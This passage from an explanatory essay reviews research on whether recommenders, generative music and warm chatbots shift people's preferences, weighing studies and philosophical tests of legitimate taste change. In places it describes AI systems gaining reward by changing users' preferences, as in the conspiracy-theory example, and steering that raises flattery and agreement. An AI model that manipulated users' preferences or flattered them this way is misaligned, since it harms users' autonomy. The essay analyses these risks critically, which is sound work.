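This pattern could mean that recommenders narrow taste, but there are other possible explanations. People may put on a radio station when they want an hour of similar songs, and search for themselves when they want something different. Someone who gets curious about new music may also start to search more, in which case the curiosity would explain both changes. Anderson and colleagues say they can't tell which is the cause. Their "algorithmic" category also includes editors' playlists and charts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of software that predicts one person's response.

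Their measure was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between people's scores in July 2018 and their scores a year later. But a person's taste can change while their score stays the same. If strings and jazz were completely unrelated, Joan would score 0.71 by listening equally to both and 1 by listening only to strings. She would still score 1 if she later abandoned strings for jazz. The measure shows how varied her listening is, but not what she listens to, so it could miss the kind of shift that a steering system would produce.

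Anderson and colleagues also found that, among people who listened about equally often, those who listened to varied music were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify over the following year. Free users with varied listening were up to 35 points more likely to become subscribers. If variety causes people to stay, a company has a strong commercial reason not to narrow listeners' tastes. But the pattern may exist only because people who love music are more likely both to listen widely and to pay for it.

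### Evidence that streaming widens listening

Studies that compare streaming with older ways of getting music give a more favorable picture. *Changing Their Tune* (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018) examined people who switched from buying music to a streaming subscription. It used more than two years of records from a service that tracked listening across many players, including iTunes and Spotify, which showed what people played before and after the switch (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *How Spotify Broadens Your Musical Tastes*). After half a year, the new subscribers still played substantially more music, and more varied music, though the effects had weakened somewhat. They also discovered more new music and played their best discoveries more often.

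The likely reason is price. People who buy albums have to pay to try an unfamiliar band, while subscribers can do it at no extra charge. So the study shows the effect of cheap access to a huge catalogue, and recommendations are only part of that. It doesn't contradict Anderson and colleagues, because a subscriber's listening could be more varied than when she bought albums even if the songs Spotify picks are the least varied part of it.

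In *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, Coavoux and Aussant (2025) used a 2018 French survey to match people who streamed music, films or television on platforms with similar people who didn't. The platform users reported consuming a wider range of genres and more foreign culture, and the difference was much larger for television than for music or films. Matching can account for differences that the survey recorded, such as age or education, but people who already had broad tastes may have been more likely to subscribe.

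Coavoux and Aussant present this as evidence against the "filter bubble", the idea that personalization traps people in a narrow range of content. It is good evidence against the strong version, that using a platform leaves people with less variety than they would have had without one. A weaker version could still be true, because users might have had even more variety with a different recommender. The researchers also think platforms may have their effect mainly by changing what is on the market, not how people experience it. They add that variety rose on average, but by very different amounts across social groups, which widened the gap between them.

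A generator would also make it cheap to experiment, so Joan might use hers to try styles she would never have paid for. She would get the benefit of a large catalogue only if she asked for unfamiliar styles or the software offered them.

### Attempts to develop an unfamiliar taste

None of the studies of consumption asked people what they would like if they had the same choices as before. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo came closer in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) by repeatedly measuring attitudes to an unfamiliar genre. They studied 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't often listen to electronic music, over 12 weeks. For four of those weeks, participants heard a three-minute mix every weekday. Half heard a different kind of electronic music each day, and the others heard only trance, a fast and energetic kind.

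The researchers measured openness on a scale from 0 to 5 by asking whether people would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a week, every day and so on. Openness rose significantly right after the four weeks of listening, but a month later it was no longer significantly higher than at the start (p = 0.16). In the paper's summary, the researchers credit the variety of the music with helping to increase openness, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much their openness changed.

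Scores had little room to rise because the median participant started at 4, which means being willing to listen twice a week. The music also lasted only an hour in total. Every participant heard electronic music, so nobody can tell how much their answers would have changed just from filling in the same questionnaire six times.

On the test of unconscious attitudes, by contrast, participants' associations with electronic genres moved toward neutral. The researchers estimated whether these associations were good or bad from how quickly participants sorted pleasant words, unpleasant words and genre names. At the end of the study, participants said they appreciated electronic music more than before, rating their current appreciation at an average of 3.67 on a five-point scale and their earlier appreciation at 3.07. But they rated their earlier appreciation from memory, after three months in a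 study that was plainly about electronic music.

Variety had a clearer effect on curiosity. After each session, participants could open a playlist with the full tracks. The median number who did so was 15 in the varied group and 9 in the trance group, even though the varied group seemed to like the music slightly less. Some people in the varied group opened playlists after sessions that most of the group had disliked. Curiosity also did not match liking in the exploration experiments that Zajonc cited.

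In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen tested whether nudging people to explore a music genre would keep working after one session. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024), the experiment followed four randomly assigned groups of Spotify users for six weeks. In the first session, some people started with a playlist that represented a genre, and others with one adjusted to their own taste. The nudges led people to explore more at first, but the effect gradually wore off. Some change remained in their listening profiles.

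That remaining change is the best hint from these experiments that a recommender can start a lasting new taste. But a profile records what people play, so the change might reflect a few new favorites that people kept replaying rather than a general liking for the genre.

Recommending unfamiliar genres can also reduce engagement. The same survey describes an experiment in which a book app recommended genres that users didn't normally prefer. Users chose a wider range of books but spent less time on the app. A company that judged the change by time spent would have dropped it, even if some readers would eventually have come to like the new genres.

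These experiments were all designed to broaden people's listening or reading. They provide little evidence on whether a recommender can move people toward tastes that suit the company, because none of them compared systems with different planning horizons.

### What simulated users can show

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two conventional recommenders with two generative ones. They used language models to play the users, because it would take years to test several recommenders on real people and retrain each one as their tastes developed. The generative recommenders write out a short code for the next product to recommend. That product already exists, so the simulation doesn't cover software that makes something new.

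The researchers gave each simulated user a profile based on a real Amazon customer's purchases. In each of 15 rounds, the recommender offered five products, the simulated user picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on everyone's choices. They simulated about 5,000 users for office products and 20,000 for toys and games.

In most cases, the range of categories each user saw narrowed over time, usually more slowly with the generative recommenders. The researchers measured how similar two users' recommendations were by dividing the number of products their lists shared by the number of different products on the two lists combined. If two lists of five have one product in common, this overlap is 1/9, or about 0.11. For office products, the average overlap after the last round was 0.22 and 0.14 with the two conventional recommenders, and 0.11 and 0.06 with the two generative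 ones. Popular products' share of the recommendations grew with all four.

Some narrowing was easier to see in the codes than in the lists. The first part of a code stands for a broad group of products. With one generative recommender, the ten most common first parts accounted for 27 percent of recommendations in the first round and 87 percent in the last. It still recommended a variety of products, but from far fewer groups. If a music generator narrowed like this, Joan might hear a new melody every day and not notice that every piece was for strings.

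These results show how the four recommenders behave with users who follow certain rules, but not whether real users follow those rules. The simulated users had to pick one of the five products every time and couldn't leave or shop elsewhere. Every five rounds, a language model rewrote their profiles based on what they had picked, so a user who chose the best of five staplers might be rewritten as someone who likes staplers. As in the simulations of steering, much of the effect on preferences was assumed.

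Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the simulated users against real behavior and ran each setup only once. They offer the results as a comparison of recommenders, not an estimate of how much real people's choices would narrow. Simulating the Spotify podcast experiment would be a useful check. Real listeners mostly went back to their old habits once the personalized suggestions stopped. If simulated listeners didn't, the simulation would be making preferences too easy to change.

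### Preference shift or change in consumption

The table compares the studies by what they measured and for how long.

| Study | Design | Main outcome | Duration | Does it show a preference shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Randomized boost to sleep reminders on a video platform | More use, especially late at night | One week, then eight weeks of follow-up | No; they attribute the lasting change mainly to the recommender's learning |
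| Adomavicius and colleagues | Laboratory experiments with altered predictions | Ratings moved toward the prediction | Ratings given immediately | A shift in stated liking for one item, not in lasting taste |
| Holtz and colleagues | Randomized podcast suggestions on Spotify | More streaming, less variety per person, more variety across people | Two weeks, then two and a half months of follow-up | No; consumption changed, and the effects mostly faded |
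| Anderson and colleagues | Analysis of Spotify listening histories | Less variety in music that Spotify selected | Snapshots over a year | No; consumption only, with the cause unclear |
| Datta and colleagues | Listening records before and after people took up streaming | More music and more variety | Effects after half a year | No; consumption only, probably because variety became cheaper |
| Coavoux and Aussant | Matched comparison in a French survey | Wider range of genres among platform users | One survey | No; reported consumption at one time |
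| Porcaro and colleagues | Two randomized groups, both hearing electronic music | Openness to the genre rose briefly | Four weeks of listening within a 12-week study | Possibly a temporary one, but without an unexposed group |
| Liang and Willemsen | Randomized nudges toward music genres | More exploration at first, and some change in listening profiles | Six weeks | Possibly, but listening profiles measure consumption |
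| Yang and colleagues | Simulation with language models as users | Narrower recommendations in most cases | 15 simulated rounds | No; it had no real users |

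## Whether people keep wanting what they enjoy less

By December, Joan opens her music software before taking off her coat, but if a friend asked, she would say the songs were better in the spring. The software records only that she plays more of them than she used to, so it keeps making the same kind. Most field studies of recommender systems would have missed this too, because they measured what people played but not how much they enjoyed it.

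### Wanting and liking in the brain

The best evidence that wanting can grow without liking comes from research on addiction. Robinson and Berridge (2024) review three decades of this research in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, starting with rats. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Researchers can therefore judge how much a rat likes a food separately from how hard it works to get it.

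Berridge once believed, like most neuroscientists, that dopamine produced pleasure. But rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the brain's main reward areas still licked their lips normally when researchers put sugar water in their mouths, even though they never ate, drank or pursued anything on their own. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without making them like it more.

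Robinson and Berridge theorize that repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine systems of some vulnerable people overreact to the drug and its cues. Seeing a familiar bar, for example, can then trigger an intense urge to drink, even years after the person quit. Wanting can grow this way without liking falling. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking stayed high and stable. So even if Joan enjoyed her songs as much as ever, she could have come to want them out of proportion to that enjoyment.

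Patients with Parkinson's disease provide some of the clearest human evidence that people can want something more without liking it more. Up to 45 percent of those who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Some patients also take far more L-dopa, another dopamine medicine, than their doctors prescribed, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

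These patients show that people can become compulsive about ordinary activities, but the medication caused the change, not the activities. Robinson and Berridge developed their theory to explain drug addiction, but they now think some people may become sensitized through an activity alone. They cite scans in which compulsive gamblers' brains react strongly to gambling cues, though those scans can't show whether the gambling caused the reaction. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that how much people want something normally depends on how rewarding it is, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine.

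Listening to music releases dopamine, but the experiments on musical pleasure didn't test whether months of listening sensitize people. Wanting and liking may be harder to separate for songs than for sugar, since L-dopa increased people's reported pleasure in music. Only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, so any similar effect of songs would probably be limited to a minority of listeners.

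In this research, rats were more attracted to a cue that led to a reward half the time than to one that always did. If people respond similarly, a feed with one wonderful clip among several dull ones could be harder to leave than software that pleased Joan every time. Better prediction of what she likes might then reduce this risk, but a company that optimized for return visits might have a reason to make some of her songs worse.

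### Using apps more than planned

Economists have studied a related problem in social media. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) divides addiction into habit formation, where using something today increases use later, and self-control problems, where people use something more than they would have chosen in advance.

Their 2020 experiment followed about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their screen time. To test for habit formation, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group.

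To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set optional daily time limits on their own apps. Of these participants, 89 percent used the limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which would make little sense if they expected to stop when they wanted to. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, uses the results in a model of how people choose and estimates that self-control problems account for 31 percent of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The amount was under 10 minutes for 22 percent of people and over 100 minutes for 13 percent.

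Habit formation isn't necessarily bad. It can reflect learning. In Stigler and Becker's theory, for example, music listeners get more from each hour as their experience grows. People can also overuse something that is still worth having. By the brief's estimates, self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms give them benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion.

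The experiment also can't show whether people kept wanting what they enjoyed less, because the researchers didn't track how much people enjoyed each session. Someone can enjoy a whole film and still regret staying up to watch it. Paying people to cut back improved their overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. It had no significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

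Later research has found similarly small benefits from using social media less. In a 2025 study, people who gave up Facebook or Instagram for five extra weeks improved by about 0.05 standard deviations on a related index. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues note that courts and regulators still need a way to tell addictive features from engaging ones. They suggest asking whether a feature makes people want to restrict their future use or allow themselves more of it. Joan's software could ask her on Sunday how much she wants to listen that week, then compare her answer with how much she listens.

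### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured liking and signs of wanting in the same people for a month. They studied conversations with an AI model that could be made more or less "relationship-seeking". At its most relationship-seeking, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences, and behaved as if it cared about the user.

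To control the warmth, they used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces the next word. The researchers changed the activations at one layer by the formula

h′ = h + λv

where h is the original list, v is the steering vector, and λ sets its strength. If h were (2, 5) and v were (1, −2), a λ of 0.5 would give (2.5, 4) and a λ of −1 would give (1, 7). The actual lists contain thousands of numbers.

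To find v, the researchers collected pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. A training program adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the relationship-avoiding reply less likely. Subtracting v did the opposite. The model's other weights stayed the same.

A written instruction such as "be friendly" would have been simpler, but users could have overridden it. In simulated conversations, a request to change style shifted the warmth of models that followed written instructions by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the steered model's by less than 0.25. In a separate study, 297 people found that the model seemed steadily warmer as λ rose and that its replies remained coherent.

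The vector changed more than warmth. As λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used, the model's score on tests of flattery and excessive agreement rose from 37 to 89 percent. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore have come from the model agreeing with people.

### What a month of conversation did

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly set each person's model to one of five strengths, from −1 to 1, and kept it there throughout. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, with a model that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and, about a month later, answered questions again.

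The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0) in the four-week trial. Differences are in points on a 100-point scale, except for the two health measures, which are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Yes |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | Yes |
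| How helpful it was | +0.2 | No |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Yes |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Yes |
| Emotional health | −0.02 SD | No |
| Social health | +0.05 SD | No |

The warm models' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Boredom with warmth explains only about half of this change. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly 4 points. If both trends continued, the advantage would disappear after about six weeks, but the trial was too short to show whether they would.

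Appeal and most measures of attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and people reacted less well to the warmest model. A company that assumed users always prefer more warmth could therefore make its model too warm. Kirk and colleagues also conclude that short-term ratings, the kind companies usually train models on, overestimate how much people will like warmth in the long run.

Sadness at the end of each week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points per week, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Over the same period, people felt less understood by the model. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people continuing to want the conversations while liking them less.

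However, sadness at an ending is an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the model, and people can be sad to lose something without having come to want it more. The researchers also fixed the number of conversations and paid people to take part, so participants could not show wanting by choosing to talk more.

The study included one test of behavior. At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. About 44 percent said goodbye, compared with 28 percent after a single conversation. But the goodbye rate didn't differ significantly between the warm and cold models overall, partly because many people with the coldest model also said goodbye, perhaps out of curiosity.

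The result for future demand is more relevant to preference shaping. Before and after the month, participants rated how likely they were to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future. Those who had used warm models scored 5.8 points higher than those who had used cold ones, after adjustment for their first answers. Discussing personal matters rather than policy raised scores by 7.4 points. In the single-conversation trial, neither warmth nor topic had a significant effect a month later.

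Because the researchers assigned the models at random, this is better evidence of a preference shift than most of the recommender studies provide. But people gave their final answers just after a month of daily conversations, so the shift may have faded afterward, and what people say they'll do only roughly predicts what they do. The study also compared warm models with cold ones, so part of the difference could have come from cold models putting people off.

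Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether their liking and their sadness at endings rose or fell. For 23 percent, liking fell while sadness rose, which they describe as showing signals of dependency. This label is too strong for many of these people because the classification ignores the size of each change, so someone whose liking fell by half a point could qualify. They estimate that one more person shows the pattern for every 20 who use a warm model instead of a cold one. Together with their other figures, this implies a rate of about 26 percent with warm models and 21 percent with cold ones, so most of those who showed the pattern with a warm model might also have shown it with a cold one.

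Warm models improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month and didn't carry over to their emotional or social health. Talking to AI may still help in some cases, since people who discussed policy for a month had better emotional health than people in the single-conversation trial, by 0.16 standard deviations. Those who discussed personal matters had about the same emotional health as people in that trial. The researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

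### From conversation to songs

Joan may react differently to songs than to a chatbot, which converses with her. Feeling understood and sad to say goodbye may depend on that exchange. The decline in liking might not carry over to music either. In Madison and Schiölde's four-week study, people came to like unfamiliar music more as they heard it again, mostly in the background.

The trial also did not optimize the model for each person. Its personalized model received summaries of earlier conversations, but it never measured a person's reaction and adjusted its warmth. This personalization had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people rated the model, but that is weak evidence against the idea that Joan's software would be unusually powerful. A closed loop could have made the model less warm when someone tired of it, which might have kept liking higher. If the loop had counted only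 return visits, though, it might have favored whatever increased wanting.

Finally, nearly all the measures were self-reports. People may say they feel sad because the wording of the question leads them to, or give lower ratings in the fourth week because they are tired of filling in forms. A music trial could avoid some of these problems by measuring wanting through behavior, as Mas-Herrero and colleagues did when they asked people to bid their own money on songs. If Joan bid more each month for another hour of music but rated each hour no higher, that would be much better evidence than her listening time that her wanting had separated from her enjoyment.

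### Trials that last for weeks

In the closest trial of media generated for individuals, *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026), researchers used AI to put people's faces on the bodies of fitter people doing crunches and wall-sits (holding a sitting position against a wall). For 28 days, one group was assigned to watch these videos before exercising, while a control group exercised without them. The videos helped people improve faster at first, and the group that watched them performed better throughout, but its improvement slowed after about two weeks. In interviews, people described getting used to the videos.

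Only 31 people took part, and 15 were still active by the end. He and colleagues designed the videos to motivate exercise, so the results provide little evidence about whether people enjoyed watching them or wanted more.

Studies of music made for individuals have been shorter or had other aims. In *NoRe* (Park and Cho, 2025), 15 people spent seven days using a system that turned their journal entries into music. *From Daily Song to Daily Self* (2026) describes a 12-session study in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people wrote songs with AI. Participants described changes in how they understood and handled their emotions, but the researchers didn't compare liking with wanting. For one study in Jin's review, researchers composed music from orthodontic patients' own brain activity and gave it to them every day for a week to reduce their pain.

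Jin suggests that music that never repeats could keep people from getting used to it, but says this still needs testing. The exercise trial can't settle the question because new participants in the video group received only four videos each. They might have stayed interested longer with a new video every morning, or tired of watching themselves exercise.

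## When a change of taste is legitimate

Suppose that after a year of listening to generated string music, Joan is bored by the jazz records she used to love. Suppose too that her preferences have really changed and that the software caused the change. She enjoys the string music as much as she ever enjoyed jazz, and she is content. Has anything gone wrong?

A piano teacher could have had the same effect. After a year of Bach, a pupil may find that the pop songs she used to love bore her, and her parents will probably be pleased. Friends change each other's tastes, and artists change the tastes of whole generations. *Constructive Alignment* points out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately change what people want, and that Aristotle thought moral education should do so through habit. So showing that software changed Joan's taste isn't enough to show that the change was illegitimate.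 *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible changes of preference from manipulation, and we need a way to tell which happened to Joan.

### Asking Joan in December

The simplest test is to ask her. She says she is glad she found the software and doesn't miss jazz, but the software helped shape the tastes she is judging by.

In *Sour grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster (1983) explores this problem through the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If a fair arrangement is one that satisfies people's wants, then it is fair to keep the grapes from the fox, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, and his indifference can't justify the exclusion that caused it. Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive.

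Unlike the fox, Joan could have played jazz at any time. But a company that cited her contentment to defend its software would be making the same mistake. It would be arguing that she lost nothing when the jazz stopped because she doesn't like jazz, even though she doesn't like it because it stopped. Her approval therefore can't settle the question. This doesn't show that the software harmed her, since the Bach pupil's gratitude is also a result of her lessons.

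A similar problem arises with nudges, which make one option easier to choose without removing the others. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it by their own standards. Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's objection to this test, which is that if a nudge leads to a life-changing decision, people may approve of it afterward only because the decision changed their values.

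Nobody could tell from Joan's satisfaction alone whether a system serves its users very well or has changed them so that it seems to. But a randomized trial could compare its users with people who never had it, so Ashton and Franklin are too pessimistic when they conclude that nobody can know which is true once the system has influenced its users.

*Constructive Alignment* nevertheless makes the later self's approval one of its conditions, measured by how dissatisfied people would be with what happened, given the preferences they end up with. A system could meet this condition by making people easy to satisfy, so the other conditions are necessary too. One is that the system shouldn't create too much conflict between people's immediate wants and their longer-term commitments.

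### Asking Joan in January

In January, Joan would have objected to losing her taste for jazz. Her opinion then seems more trustworthy because the software hadn't influenced her yet. But if people could only change in ways they approved of beforehand, they would miss much of what they could learn.

Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, illustrates the difficulty by imagining that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. You would normally decide by imagining both lives and comparing them, but you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one. You could ask the vampires, who all recommend it, but becoming vampires may have changed what they care about, and it would change what you care about too. Paul argues that the decision to have a child can pose the same problem, because you can't know what the experience is like beforehand and it may change your values.

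Joan can't know in January how string music will sound to her after a thousand pieces. But she knows what it is like to love jazz, so she can judge what she would lose better than what she would gain. A test that relied on her judgment in January would be biased toward keeping her tastes as they are.

Paul calls an experience transformative only if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned otherwise and permanently changes something central to you. Trying a new food usually doesn't count, because you can dislike it and move on. It therefore matters whether Joan can learn to enjoy jazz again. If a month of listening would be enough, her earlier objection is fairly weak. It is much stronger if the loss is permanent and she used to play saxophone in a band.

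The philosopher Agnes Callard has a different reason for not judging every change of taste by the person's earlier values. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she recalls giving up vegetarianism to be a good guest to her relatives in Hungary, a change she could explain by the value she already placed on hospitality. When she started a doctorate in classics, she couldn't say exactly what she hoped to gain, because she was trying to learn to value something new, which she calls aspiration. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) gives the example of someone trying to appreciate classical music. The person's existing values can't fully justify the effort, but the change is still her own work, because she knows her appreciation is incomplete and tries to improve it. If we accepted only changes that a person's earlier values could justify, we would have to reject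 much of what a liberal education is for.

Joan wasn't aspiring to anything when she lost interest in jazz. For Callard, a change is a person's own work if she makes it for what she sees as good reasons. Otherwise it happens to her, as when someone gradually loses an accent while living abroad. Joan's boredom is more like the lost accent, so the company can't say it helped her become the listener she was trying to be. But most people outgrow their teenage tastes without trying, and that doesn't mean anyone wronged them.

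In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew offers a compromise between a person's earlier and later selves. While deciding whether to adopt a child, he wondered whether to rely on his current values or those he would have as a parent. He argues that he should treat himself as a group of selves with different values and combine their judgments.

Here is a simple version for Joan. In January, she would rate a year of ordinary music 8 and a year of generated music 4. If she had ordinary music, she would still rate that year 8 in December. If she had generated music, she would rate it 9 by then. Let w be the weight of her January rating. The generated year then scores

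4w + 9(1 − w)

which is more than 8 only if w is below 0.2. If the software made her so easy to please that she rated the year 10 in December, the generated year would win whenever w was below 1/3. A company could therefore improve its score by producing a more enthusiastic later self. Pettigrew's method is meant for people making their own choices, and it works less well when a company can influence which later self gets a say. It also assumes that a 9 in December means the same as a 9 in January.

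### Comparing her with a Joan who never used the software

A third test compares Joan's taste with the taste she would have developed without the software.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) develops a mathematical version of this idea. Standard methods give a system one fixed reward function, which scores the results of its actions. The paper instead writes the reward function as R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same person can give the same song different scores at different times. In the paper, a system influences someone if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

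Their main example is a man, Bob, whose system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100. That exposure also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that adds up his reactions as they occur gains by converting him.

The researchers compare eight possible goals for such a system.

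| What the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment, added up over time | It can gain by changing the person, as with Bob |
| Their final preferences | It can ignore everything they wanted before |
| Their initial preferences | It can prevent them from changing their mind |
| The preferences they would have developed without the system | It can't help them improve on those preferences |
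| Their preferences at each moment, as long as these develop exactly as they would have without the system | It may be able to do very little |
| Their current preferences, one step at a time | It can still influence them, and it can't plan ahead |
| One set of preferences that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgment |
| All the preferences they could come to have, none of which may be worse served than without the system | It may have to do nothing |

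Even a system that serves only a person's initial preferences can change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he was.

The last goal in the table is the most cautious. Suppose that, compared with having no software, Joan's January self would rate a year of strings −2 and her December self would rate it +5. Under this goal, the software can't give her only strings, because her January self would be worse off. Adding some jazz might change the ratings to +3 and +2, which would be allowed. But the goal covers every set of preferences Joan could come to have. If she could become someone who disliked all generated music, that possible Joan might reject both options. *Constructive Alignment*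 objects that doing nothing always meets this goal, so it would probably often be the recommended choice. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the goal can be too restrictive.

It isn't clear what "doing nothing" would mean for Joan. She might have listened to the radio, her own records, an ordinary streaming service or nothing at all, and each would have affected her taste differently. Carroll's earlier work on penalizing preference shifts used random recommendations as a baseline, but that doesn't tell us what "doing nothing" would mean for her. We could compare the generator with whatever Joan would most likely have done instead, but if she would have used a streaming service that also narrowed her listening, the generator would look harmless.

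Carroll and colleagues also show that we can't always judge from the scores alone whether a change is good. If we replace the conspiracy theories in Bob's example with piano practice, the same scores could fit a good teacher whose pupil hated the first lesson. To tell the two cases apart, we have to know what changed and how.

### How the change happened

A fourth test is whether the influence was open, whether Joan could resist it, and whether it engaged her own judgment. The piano teacher does well on all three. The pupil knows the lessons are meant to change how she hears music, she can quit, and the teacher can explain what to listen for in a fugue.

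Openness is hard to define. Elster saw nothing wrong with people deliberately adjusting their wants to their circumstances, but Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that he never clearly distinguished this from what the fox does when it decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. The fox's change of preference isn't illegitimate just because it was unconscious, since we don't consciously decide to become hungry or sleepy either. Colburn argues that an influence undermines autonomy when it is covert, meaning that it could not explain the person's preference if the person knew about it. For example, a cinema might flash pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice. People then want ice cream and think they want it for its own sake. Once they learn about the pictures, they have to find another reason for wanting it or treat the desire as an unwanted craving.

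By this standard, much depends on how Joan explains her boredom. If she says "I've heard so many strings that I've gone off jazz," she knows the cause and can still be bored. If she says "jazz was never very good," she is closer to the fox, because she would have to reconsider once she learned what the software had done. The faint dance beat in the earlier example might also be covert, if it worked only because she didn't notice it. But Colburn doesn't claim that every influence that isn't covert is acceptable. A company could tell Joan that it was changing her taste and still make it very hard for her to stop.

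Whether Joan can resist depends partly on the controls she has. Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about what they prefer and about how their preferences should change. The software could ask Joan in January, "If you start skipping jazz, should I keep playing some?" Her answer would give it an instruction that didn't depend on what she came to like later. This is only a partial solution, because other people can shape these higher-level preferences too. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to be an obedient wife. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she did. It would be odd to say that learning to like washing them makes her more autonomous.

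In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) considers how recommenders affect authenticity, or being true to oneself. He focuses on two parts: acting on desires you endorse on reflection, and understanding yourself. He argues that current recommenders do badly at the first because they rely on behavior that can't show which desires people endorse.

Brown thinks recommenders can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realized that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending things with lesbian or bisexual themes. Brown contrasts her with Farah, an imaginary progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslims. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives, when the system was only responding to her neighborhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders that people can control and that explain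 their recommendations. He admits that too much control could prevent discoveries like House's.

Joan could make Farah's mistake and decide that her true self loves strings, when the software had only amplified a slight difference in how often she skipped songs. A message like "you're hearing less jazz because you skipped it slightly more often in January" would help her avoid this, while "you're a strings person" might encourage it. Ashton and Franklin cite an experiment in which researchers secretly altered people's stated preferences, and many then changed their views to match the false record.

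Requiring influence to engage a person's judgment can be too strict. A great saxophonist may change Joan's taste without giving her any reasons, and a friend may do it by playing the same album on every car journey. But the saxophonist doesn't monitor her reactions, and the friend can't control everything she hears. It seems fair to expect more openness from a system that does both. On these facts, Joan's software probably didn't manipulate her, since nobody aimed to change her and the influence may not have been covert. But if the company could see that she was losing a taste she valued and could easily have warned her, it should have.

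European law sets a much higher threshold. Franklin and colleagues quote a 2021 draft of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which covered subliminal techniques. The final version, which has applied since February 2025, also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It bans an AI system that uses any of these techniques if the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Losing interest in jazz would almost certainly not qualify. A separate ban on systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation could matter more for a child's music software, but it also requires significant harm.

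### Whether pleasure is all that matters

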